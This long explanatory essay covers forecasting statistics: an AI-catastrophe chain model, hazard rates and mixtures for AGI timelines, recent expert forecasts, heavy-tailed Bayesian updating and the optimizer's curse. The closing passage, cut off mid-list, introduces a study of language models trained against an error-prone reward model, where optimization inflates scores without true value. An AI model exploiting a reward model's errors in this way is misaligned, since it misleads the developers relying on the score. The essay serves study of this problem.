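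One commenter proposed doing this with real models, by having people rate several and averaging the results. Froolow agreed that structure deserved more work but had found only one published model with probabilities for each step. He suggested that people who favoured a different structure should publish one, which is fair, but a lack of published alternatives isn't evidence for the chain. Froolow also tried merging some of the steps. The lowest simulated risks disappeared and very low risks became somewhat less common, but the distribution stayed skewed. The merged model is still a chain, so this test doesn't answer the objection. Froolow acknowledged that the model allows for only one AGI, while people might have to contain one system after another.

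In a later essay, Froolow replaced the chain of steps with a model in which the order of events matters. The outcome of each simulation depends on whether an AI catastrophe, an unrelated disaster or a complete solution to the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) comes first. Froolow drew the dates from the 2022 survey but fixed the probability of each step at its mean, so that any change in the estimate would come from the structure. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

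The change came from people's uncertainty about dates. The median respondent expected the catastrophe in the mid-2050s and the solution in 2060, so in a model that used only medians, the solution would always arrive too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, and the simulation includes their views. Delaying the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to find a solution.

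Froolow warned that the race rests on strong assumptions of its own, for example that researchers solve alignment all at once and that this removes the whole risk. The race may also lower the risk twice for the same reason, because respondents who expected an early solution had probably already lowered their estimates of the probability that AI would escape human control.

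## Dates: skewed timelines and mixtures with two humps

Froolow's race needed a date for each event, and the estimate changed once those dates had distributions instead of single values. Unlike an estimate of accident damage, a timeline must be revised each year the event doesn't happen, because that year's dates are ruled out. The shape of the distribution determines how likely the forecaster should then consider the remaining dates.

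### Hazard rates

The *hazard rate* is the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it hasn't happened yet. For a density $f$ and cumulative distribution $F$, it is

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1-F(t)}.$$

The hazard, meaning the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already, is often easier to judge than the whole probability distribution. A forecaster can ask herself whether the event would seem closer or further away if 2040 came and it still hadn't happened.

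An exponential distribution has a constant hazard, so it suits an event that could come in any year without warning, such as a single lucky insight. If the event needs $k$ such insights one after another, at the same rate, the total wait follows an *Erlang* distribution, a gamma distribution with whole-number shape parameter $k$. For $k$ above 1, the hazard starts at zero and climbs towards a ceiling, because it is increasingly likely over time that only the last insight is missing. In a Weibull distribution with shape parameter $k$, the hazard is proportional to $t^{k-1}$, so it rises if $k$ is above 1 and falls if $k$ is below 1.

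A lognormal's hazard rises and then falls. The log-logistic's hazard does the same if its shape parameter $\beta$ is above 1, but the distribution has a power-law tail. For a log-logistic with median $m$, the chance of waiting longer than $t$ is $1/(1+(t/m)^\beta)$.

Suppose it is the start of 2027 and six forecasters all have a median of ten years.

| Family | Hazard over time | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance in 2031 if not before | Median further wait from end of 2030 | Chance today of a wait over 50 years |
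| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | Constant | 24% | 6.7% | 10 years | 3% |
| Erlang, $k=3$ | Rises to a ceiling | 9% | 6.4% | 6.7 years | 0.02% |
| Weibull, $k=2$ | Rises without limit | 10% | 6.0% | 6.8 years | almost 0 |
| Weibull, $k=0.5$ | Falls | 35% | 5.0% | 23 years | 21% |
| Lognormal, $\sigma=1$ | Rises, then falls | 18% | 7.8% | 8.6 years | 5% |
| Log-logistic, $\beta=1.5$ | Rises, then falls | 20% | 7.4% | 9.1 years | 8% |

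The distributions all give the event a 5% to 8% chance of happening in 2031, so a question about that year alone would hardly distinguish them. They differ much more in the remaining wait, and the gap grows as years pass without the event. After 20 such years, the median remaining wait is 3.6 years under the Erlang and 12 years under the lognormal.

A falling hazard can come from uncertainty about a yearly chance that never changes, as in Davidson's prior, rather than from the event getting harder. Someone who thinks yearly chances of 20% and 2% are equally likely starts with an 11% chance for the first year. After ten years without the event, she should be 88% confident in the 2% figure, which lowers her chance for the next year to 4%.

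### Why a normal misleads

The philosopher Toby Ord gives his timeline for transformative AI in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought. His median is 12 years after the essay, in 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

No normal distribution comes close to matching these quantiles. One with a median of 12 years and a 10% quantile of 3 years has a standard deviation of 7 years, which puts its 90% quantile at 21 years instead of 100 and gives a 4% chance that the event has already happened. If we match the 10% and 90% quantiles instead, the median moves to 2077 and the chance that the event has already happened rises to 9%.

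The hazard rate of a normal distribution also rises without limit, so someone who used the first of these curves and was still waiting after 30 years would have to expect the event within about another year and a half. That might be reasonable for a late building project, where most of the work is visibly complete, but it is a strange belief about a technology that has already taken more than twice as long as expected.

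Ord's numbers are even more skewed than a lognormal. A lognormal through 3 and 100 years has a median of 17 years, but his is 12. To fit all three numbers, he would need a more flexible curve or a mixture.

### The chance of "never"

If there is a probability $q$ that the event never happens, the cumulative curve is $(1-q)\,G(t)$, where $G$ is the cumulative distribution of the date if the event does happen. Any $q$ above zero makes the mean date infinite. Averaging over $G$ alone gives the same date whether $q$ is 1% or 90%, so that average is a poor summary of a timeline.

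The median is still finite as long as $q$ is below 50%, and it is the date at which $G$ reaches $0.5/(1-q)$. With a 20% chance of "never", this is the 62.5% quantile of $G$, so a lognormal with a median of ten years and $\sigma = 1$ gives an overall median of nearly 14 years. If ten years pass without the event, the probability of "never" rises from 20% to 33%. Any positive probability of "never" also makes the hazard eventually fall towards zero, even if $G$ is an Erlang.

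This step is easy to miss in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May. The experts gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens. AGI here means a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a conditional median of 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other forecasting questions, gave 80% and 2047.

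The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$, not 50%, because the 50% applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which has an 80% chance. Their conditional quartiles were 2039 and 2065, so the overall chance is roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. This puts the overall median in the late 2050s.

Even the 40% is only approximate, because both inputs are medians across people, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Imagine three panellists:

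| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns, 80% and 50%, gives 40%, but the median panellist's chance by 2050 is 20%. Only the individual answers can show how large this error is in the real survey. The 20% left over from the 80% median includes AGI in 2120 and AGI that the panel fails to recognise, so it isn't a probability of "never". The cut-off at 2100 hides the long tail that some panellists may have had in mind.

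### Building a mixture

A single distribution family is awkward for someone who thinks in scenarios. She might believe that today's methods will lead to transformative AI fairly soon if they work at all, and that otherwise it could take generations. She can turn these beliefs into a mixture in four steps.

1. Write down scenarios that can't both be true and that together cover everything, including "never".
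2. Give each scenario a weight, which is her probability that it is the true one.
3. For each scenario except "never", choose a distribution over dates on the assumption that the scenario is true. Doubt about the scenario belongs in the weight, so widening the curve because of it counts the same doubt twice.
4. Add up the weighted cumulative curves, $F(t) = \sum_i w_i F_i(t)$, and check the quantiles that result.

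Suppose she leaves out "never" at first and gives equal weight to two lognormals with medians of 4 and 40 years, each with $\sigma = 0.8$.

| Years from now | Probability | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 | 2% | 2.1% |
| 1–2 | 8% | 7.6% |
| 2–4 | 15% | 7.7% |
| 4–8 | 16% | 4.1% |
| 8–16 | 13% | 1.6% |
| 16–32 | 15% | 0.9% |
| 32–64 | 17% | 0.5% |
| 64–128 | 10% | 0.2% |

From the second row down, each period is twice as long as the one before, so the middle column shows the distribution's shape on a log scale. It has two humps, with a shallow dip between 8 and 16 years. The last column shows the shape in ordinary years, where it has only one hump. The late scenario has as much probability as the early one, but spread over so many years that no single late year gets much.

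Whether a timeline has two humps can depend on the axis. The same beliefs can look like two separate eras on a log scale and like an early peak with a long tail when charted in years.

Her overall median is 12.6 years, which lies in the dip and isn't typical of either scenario. It is also sensitive to the weights. Moving ten percentage points from one scenario to the other changes the median to 8 or 19 years, depending on the direction, and taking 10% equally from the two and giving it to "never" raises it to 17 years. When a timeline has two humps like this, the weights and the two separate medians are more informative than an overall median.

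She should also update the weights as time passes. The chance that the event takes more than ten years is 12.6% under the early lognormal and 95.8% under the late one. After ten years without it, the weight on the early scenario is therefore

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.126}{0.5 \times 0.126 + 0.5 \times 0.958} \approx 12\%.$$

Her median remaining wait is then 27 years, more than double what it was at the start. After four years, the weight on the early hump would already be down to a third. Someone who keeps saying "fifty-fifty" throughout the decade is making the same mistake as Alex with the button.

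### When a mixture has two humps

An equal mixture of two normals with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ has two humps exactly when their means are more than $2\sigma$ apart. If the means are at $-a$ and $a$, the density is flat at the midpoint by symmetry, and its second derivative there has the same sign as $a^2 - \sigma^2$. The midpoint is therefore a dip if $a > \sigma$ and a peak otherwise. For example, normals centred on 2035 and 2055 merge into one hump if their standard deviation is 12 years, but form two humps if it is 8.

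The logarithm of a lognormal variable is normal, so the same condition applies on a log scale. With $\sigma = 0.8$, one median must be more than $e^{1.6} \approx 5$ times the other. The forecaster's medians differ by a factor of 10, so the mixture has two humps on the log scale. A second hump on a linear scale of years would require a factor of about 17.

The hazard gives a more general test. The density equals $h(t)$ times the probability of having waited that long, and differentiating this product shows that the density rises only when

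$$h'(t) > h(t)^2.$$

The density over years therefore has a second hump only if the hazard starts rising again. At a hazard of 3% a year, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point a year is enough to make the density rise. In the worked example, the hazard falls from nearly 10% in the third year to about 2.5% in the twentieth and then stays there for decades, so the density keeps declining.

### Soon or much later

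Benjamin Todd sets out the best-known argument for this kind of timeline in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he updated in October 2026. He attributes AI progress to growth in computing power and in the research workforce, and argues that neither can keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030. The computing power available for AI is tripling every year, partly because chip production is being diverted from phones and other products, and AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced capacity. Only one company makes the machines that print such chips, and Todd thinks it may be able to expand world production by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow by about 50% a year. He expects workforce growth to slow in the early 2030s too, unless AI can replace researchers by then.

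As a toy example, suppose AGI needs between 1 and a million times today's computing power, and each of the six tenfold steps is equally likely to be the one that brings it. If computing power triples every year, the world covers 8% of that range annually on a log scale, compared with 2.9% at 50% growth. If growth slows from the first rate to the second at the end of 2030, the hazard drops from 10% in 2030 to 4% in 2031. The density falls to a lower level and stays there, without a second hump.

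Todd's own weights have the same pattern. He very roughly gives 40% to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one in which transformative AI arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a long one in which the world looks fairly normal for decades. If we read "fast" as arrival by the end of 2029, the yearly chance is about 16% until then and 11% a year for the next six years. He says the weights can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. He also says that if AI brings in trillions of dollars, companies could get around the bottlenecks by paying for far more power plants and chip factories. The slowdown is therefore least certain in scenarios where AI is already close to transformative.

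The other argument is that current AI may lack something it needs to automate research. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin said that evidence from the first half of the year had shortened his timelines by about a year, and that fully automated AI research seemed plausible by 2028. But he still saw a very real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Current training methods may not produce abilities such as original insight or learning from few examples. Nobody outside the companies knows how much training on tasks with checkable answers, like coding, improves performance on messy ones, like running a business, and nobody at all knows how many skills an AI needs before it can do AI research by itself. If computing power limits experiments, replacing every researcher with an AI might only double the pace of research.

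Whether missing breakthroughs create a second hump depends on how many are missing. A single insight that could come in any year has a constant hazard, so it adds only a tail. If several insights must come in sequence, the hazard of completing the sequence rises over time, which can create a hump. For example, if the forecaster replaces her late lognormal with an Erlang distribution for five such steps, also with a median of 40 years, the mixture's density falls to about 0.8% a year around year 16, then rises to a second peak of 1.2% around year 34. A long international pause with a known end date could also produce a second hump.

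Todd's argument about inputs gives no reason for the hazard to rise again after it falls, so by itself it supports an early peak and a long tail. Anyone who adds a second hump to a distribution over years should be able to say what will make the event more likely in 2055 than in 2045.

### Broad timelines

Ord thinks the usual debate between short and long timelines is a mistake for most people. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, and anyone with a narrow distribution has to assume the experts who disagree with them are almost certainly wrong. He also points out that the experts' own distributions are broad. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for short timelines. Ord cites his distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on arrival by then.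 His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord divides this distribution by American presidential terms, and it is simple to work out the hazards.

| Presidential term | Kokotajlo's probability | Chance if it hasn't happened before | The same chance per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 11% |
| Next | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| The one after | 13% | 35% | 10% |
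| Later | 24% | – | – |

In Kokotajlo's curve, the yearly chance rises to a single hump and then falls, much as in a lognormal distribution. The three expert forecasts from 2023 that Ord compares also have one hump each. Ord suggests that a simple mixture of those three would be a reasonable choice.

A planner who acted only on the most likely term would ignore 65% of Kokotajlo's probability. Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. A book that needs five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, and founding a research field or an organisation can easily be worthwhile despite that reduction.

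Some of the essay's readers accept the broad distribution but reply that most plans should still favour early dates. Work may do more good if AI arrives soon, because fewer people are working on the problem now, the danger may be greater and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's. They add that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. Whether most plans should favour early dates depends on the size of this advantage. If work is three times as valuable when AI arrives within five years, Ord's 20% has a weight of $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$, against 0.8 for all later dates. Early arrival should then get 43% of the attention, far more than 20% but less than half. If work is ten times as valuable, early arrival should get 71%.

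Ord accepts part of this, since his Forethought essay says AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. But he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time. The two sides mostly agree about probabilities but disagree about how much more a year of work achieves in an early world, and there is very little evidence about the size of that difference.

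### The dispute over lognormal inputs

A forecaster can also derive a timeline from a model whose inputs have their own distributions. The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* used lognormals for several inputs, including the time AI progress would take to double after systems had mastered a benchmark of AI research tasks. The 10% quantile of that time was half a month and the 90% quantile was 18 months.

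A critic objected that a lognormal makes extremely short doubling times, and therefore early dates, far too likely. He proposed using an inverse Gaussian instead, a skewed curve that describes how long a randomly drifting process takes to reach a fixed level. A defender of the model replied that the two curves looked very similar when they had the same mean and variance.

The numbers for this input partly support each of them. The lognormal has a median of 3 months, a mean of 8 months and a 0.8% chance of a doubling time below a tenth of a month. An inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance cuts that chance to 0.03%. But its median is only 2.1 months and its 10% quantile is slightly lower than the lognormal's, so switching to it would delay the forecast little.

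The critic's later point was better. This input is so wide that its low values reflect uncertainty about the doubling time, not an estimate that progress will be that fast. Halving the width on the log scale raises the 10% quantile from half a month to 2.5 months if the mean stays at 8 months, but only to 1.2 months if the median stays at 3 months. The forecasters would have to decide whether they had actually judged the mean or the median.

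### The newest forecasts

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project was building its forecasts as a weighted mixture of three methods. The first extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, the second extrapolates the revenue of AI companies, and the third extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. The third gets the most weight. A simple version of it assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.25$ doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028. If the current speed-up is only 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

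All three methods produced similar dates, so the mixture is hardly wider than its parts. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, but they chose the inputs for every method and acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The forecaster Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident. It gave the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. His figures imply a yearly chance of about 24% until 2030 and 13% over the next five years. They assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects regulation or a pause would need to add a scenario for it.

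The forecasts changed sharply in November. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

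Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for such a large change. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times the past rate. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development.

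Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trend itself. He reports that between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question, but they cover actual work, which is closer than benchmark tasks to what these forecasts are about.

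A reader who can't decide between Naam and Lifland's group could give each view a weight, then adjust the weights after seeing what happens in 2027. A quiet year would shift weight towards Naam and make the median date later, and it might also leave the reader less certain about the date. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog explains that computing power and the workforce grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed produces a wider range of dates.

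## How the prior's tails decide what surprising evidence does

A surprising report, such as METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic, has two possible explanations. Either the quantity it estimates is further from what the forecaster expected than she thought likely, or the report is badly wrong. Which explanation she believes depends mostly on the tails of her prior for the quantity and of her distribution for the report's error.

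### Two normal curves

Suppose her prior for a quantity $\theta$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. Someone then gives her an estimate $x$, whose error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ (its *standard error*). Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)\times\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

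If we multiply out the squares and collect the terms in $\theta$, we get another normal curve, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\mu/\tau^2 + x/s^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/s^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1/\tau^2+1/s^2}.$$

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, weighted by *precision*, which is one over the variance.

Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimate is 10 with normal error and a standard error of 1. The precisions are equal, so the posterior mean is 5, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The forecaster is now confident that the value is near 5, even though the prior gave a value of 5 or more a chance of about one in 3.5 million, and the estimate would overshoot by 5 or more equally rarely. Her posterior is also exactly as narrow as it would have been if the estimate had matched her prior mean.

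Under these assumptions, the chance of seeing an estimate of 10 or more was below one in a trillion. The sensible reaction is to doubt one of the two normal curves, but the formula cannot account for that doubt.

### Replacing one curve with a Cauchy

The *Cauchy* distribution is a Student-t with one degree of freedom and density $1/(\pi(1+\theta^2))$. Its tails are so fat that it has no mean. A standard Cauchy puts half its probability between −1 and 1, much like a normal, but it also gives values above 10 a 3% chance. The table shows the posterior mean when a Cauchy replaces one of the normals.

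| Estimate | Normal prior, normal error | Cauchy prior, normal error | Normal prior, Cauchy error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 0.1 |

The choice between a Cauchy prior and a Cauchy error hardly matters when the estimate is 1, but at 10 it determines whether the forecaster believes the estimate. With a Cauchy prior and normal error, a true value near 10 has a density about 1% as high as the prior's peak, while an error of 10 has a density of $e^{-50}$ relative to the error distribution's peak. An unusual true value is by far the better explanation, so she believes the estimate almost completely. With a normal prior and Cauchy error, a large error is by far the better explanation, so she concludes that the estimate is badly wrong.

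The last column also falls after an estimate of about 2.5, meaning that more extreme reports move her less. People often treat wild claims this way, and a normal error curve can't reproduce this pattern.

A very wide normal prior would also let her accept the estimate of 10, but it would make her accept small, noisy results too. A mixture avoids this. Suppose she gives 90% weight to a normal with standard deviation 1 and 10% to one with standard deviation 10. An estimate of 2 then gives a posterior mean of 1.04, while an estimate of 10 gives 9.9, because such a surprising result shifts nearly all the weight to the wide component. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) recommends such mixtures for website experiments because they behave like a heavy-tailed prior and still have an exact formula.

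### When the lighter tail wins

The statisticians Philip Dawid, in 1973, and Anthony O'Hagan, in 1979, worked out when this happens in general. If the prior and the evidence conflict and one has a much heavier tail, the posterior follows the source with the lighter tail, and the other source's influence fades to nothing as the conflict grows. This is because a light tail gives very little probability to that source being far off, so under Bayes' rule it is more probable that the other source is.

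Among other conditions, the result requires the heavier density to become almost flat far from its centre, so that $f(x+c)/f(x)$ approaches 1 for any fixed $c$. Power laws and lognormals do this, but an exponential tail doesn't. If the prior density is proportional to $e^{-|\theta|}$ and the error is a standard normal, the prior always lowers a large estimate by 1, from 10 to 9 or from 100 to 99, so its effect doesn't fade as the estimate grows.

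The other curve's tail must also be clearly lighter. If both curves are Cauchy, the posterior has two humps, near 0 and near 10. Its mean is 5 again, but the density at 5 is only about a seventh of the density at the humps. This fairly describes the beliefs of someone who thinks one source must be wrong but can't tell which.

These examples have a single unknown quantity and an error of known size. Models with more unknowns need more assumptions. For instance, *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) assumes that the priors for the regression coefficients fall exponentially, and it relies on a condition about the unknown size of the errors. In a 2012 review of the field, O'Hagan and Luis Pericchi noted a gap between the models the theory covers and the models people use, according to *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*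 (2021).

A forecaster should decide how heavy to make the tails of her prior and of the study's error distribution before she sees the evidence. She can imagine a competent study reporting a value ten times her 95% quantile. The error distribution needs the heavier tail if she would doubt the study, and the prior needs it if she would doubt her own expectations.

### The optimizer's curse

Someone who compares many estimates and acts on the highest is deliberately seeking surprising evidence. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option then turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

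Let B be the option that is truly best and C the one with the highest estimate. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, and B's estimate is right on average. So on average, C's estimate is at least B's true value, which is at least C's true value. If errors can change the ranking, C's estimate is strictly higher than its true value on average.

In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets nothing. With 30 such options, the figure is about 2. The curse weakens when the true values are far apart, though less quickly than the original paper reported. A correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced its figures after a reader's comments led them to an error in their simulation:

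| Gap between the true values, in standard errors | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 (originally 0.22) | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 (originally 0.05) | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 (originally 0.00) | 98% |

Their remedy is the precision-weighted average, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, applies it to imaginary charities. The true effects follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. "Grounded" charities have estimates with a standard error of 50, and "speculative" ones have a standard error of 200. The correction multiplies each estimate by

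$$\frac{1}{1+(\text{standard error}/100)^2},$$

which is 0.8 for the grounded charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With 15 charities of each type, the averages work out as follows:

| | Grounded | Speculative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest estimate | 194 | 388 |
| True effect of that charity | 155 | 78 |

In titotal's simulations, a donor who trusted the raw estimates chose a speculative charity 93% of the time and saved about half as many lives as one who corrected them. With the correction, the donor chose a grounded charity 90% of the time and was no longer disappointed by the results. The correction works because, given any set of estimates, each posterior mean is right on average, so picking the highest one adds no bias.

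That guarantee holds only if the prior and the error distribution are right, and nobody observes the true effects of charities. Errors shared across estimates make the curse smaller, so a correction that assumes independent errors is too large. As titotal notes, long-tailed errors make the curse worse, while long-tailed true effects make it milder, because the best option is then more likely to be much better than the rest.

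Analysts also risk correcting twice. The charity evaluator GiveWell already multiplies the main estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence comes mostly from follow-ups to one experiment. titotal thinks adding a full correction for the curse on top of this would be a mistake, but doubts that scrutinizing each charity separately, as GiveWell does, is enough to correct for the selection between them.

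### Karnofsky's argument

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky made a related case in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who rank charities by a rough estimate of the good each does per dollar, however shaky that estimate is. Some of these donors argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because the stakes are so high that any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

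Most people would trust 200 restaurant reviews averaging 4.75 stars over three averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate accounted for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under the same rule, the restaurant with three reviews gets 3.97 and the one with 200 gets 4.70.

For charities, he proposed a normal prior and normally distributed estimation error, using mathematics that Dario Amodei worked out for the post. His charts show the case above, a standard normal prior and an estimate of 10, for different standard errors. When the standard error is also 10, the posterior mean is only 0.1.

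He then applied the formula to "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger demands \$10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people otherwise. Say the claimed value of paying is $X$, and the estimate is so rough that its standard error is also $X$. The posterior mean is

$$\frac{X/X^2}{1+1/X^2} = \frac{X}{X^2+1},$$

or just under $1/X$. A claim of 10 is worth 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 is worth 0.001, so a more extravagant threat deserves less attention. Someone who allows a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless may feel cautious, but still values it at $0.0001X$, which grows without limit.

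Karnofsky accepts that donors should maximise expected value but objects to calculating it without a prior. He thinks formal adjustments are usually too hard to do well, and prefers intuition, strong evidence and conclusions that several unrelated arguments support. These informal methods are still subject to the optimizer's curse, however. *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons also involve uncertainty and a search for the best option, and titotal argues that replacing a calculation with a gut feeling probably adds error.

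### How much rests on the normal prior

Toby Ord agreed in the comments that estimates should be adjusted towards a prior, just as we should expect someone who scores 150 on one IQ test to score lower on the next. But he thought a normal or lognormal prior was wrong for cases like the mugging. Even for health programmes in poor countries, he called the lognormal only a useful approximation, because some programmes do net harm and others save so much money that their cost-effectiveness is infinite. Karnofsky answered that these curves were more reasonable than Ord believed, and that most of his own arguments didn't depend on them.

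Karnofsky is largely right about the mugging. For any prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the posterior mean is close to $1/X$ when $X$ is large, because such a vague claim hardly distinguishes between the values that are likely under the prior. The result fails only if the variance is infinite. With a Cauchy prior, the posterior mean approaches about 0.95 as $X$ grows, and with a tail index below 1 it grows with $X$.

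The more important assumption is that the error grows in step with the claim. If the standard error stays at 1, even the normal prior gives an estimate of $X/2$ for a claim of $X$. Once the error is modest compared with the claim, the shape of the prior matters a lot, as the table with the Cauchy curves showed.

Estimates of cost-effectiveness usually multiply several uncertain factors, so a lognormal error is more realistic. Suppose one standard deviation of error is a factor of three. The first prior below is a lognormal with a median of 1 and the same spread as the error. The second is a Pareto with a minimum of 1 and $\alpha = 1.5$.

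| Estimate | Posterior mean, lognormal prior | Posterior mean, Pareto prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 14 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 135 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,350 | 300,000 |

The lognormal prior halves an estimate's distance from 1 on a log scale, so larger estimates lose a larger share of their value. A Pareto prior is exponential on a log scale, so it cuts every large estimate by the same 70%. Under both priors the largest estimate still ranks first, unless larger estimates also have larger percentage errors.

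The width of the prior matters too. A commenter, David Barry, considered an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, saves a life for \$100. He assumed that charities' cost-effectiveness is lognormal and that this estimate is the cutoff for the top 5%. If the middle 95% of such charities span a factor of 10 in cost-effectiveness, the typical cost is \$260 per life. If they span a factor of 10,000, it is \$4,500. Another commenter, Guy Srinivasan, pointed out that a lognormal error with a median of 1 has a mean above 1, so an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low still overstates the value on average.

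Researchers can sometimes estimate the prior from data. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, estimated how the true quality of new ideas varied across experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and found extremely fat tails. They show that a company facing such tails should test many ideas with small samples, because even small samples will reveal the rare huge successes. With thinner tails, a few large experiments are better. Small changes to a search engine may be a poor guide to charities, but the finding is good evidence against using a normal prior by default.

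### Correcting estimates of existential risk

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applies the curse to lists of threats to humanity. In the model, a researcher assesses 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law with a tail index of 1 and a minimum of one in 10 million, and the estimates have a lognormal error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. In the median simulation, the researcher overestimated the top-ranked threat by a factor of about 60,000.

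The prior largely determines this result. On a log scale, a power law with this error pulls every estimate down by about nine orders of magnitude, so an estimate of 1% ends up close to the minimum that titotal chose. The median is also the wrong average for a decision. Given an estimate of 1%, the model's median for the true probability is about one in 3 million, but its mean is about one in 85,000. Even using the mean, the estimate is about 850 times too high.

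titotal admits that the case for the power law is weak. It comes from the sizes of events like earthquakes and wars, while the model needs the spread of extinction probabilities across different kinds of threat. The correction also assumes that the researcher reports raw estimates. Someone who already started from a low prior and then gave a P(doom) of 1% has made the adjustment, and shouldn't make it again.

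### Selecting by a score with heavy-tailed error

The same mathematics applies to training AI systems. Developers often fit a *reward model* to people's ratings of a language model's answers, then train the language model to get high scores from it. The score $U$ is the true value $V$ of an answer plus an error $X$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens to $V$ when training pushes $U$ very high. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

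One of their theorems covers selection by a threshold $t$. It makes three assumptions:

1. $V$ and $X$ are independent, and $V$ has a finite mean.
2. $X$ is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent draws exceeds a very high threshold about twice as often as one draw does, because a single extreme draw is nearly always responsible.
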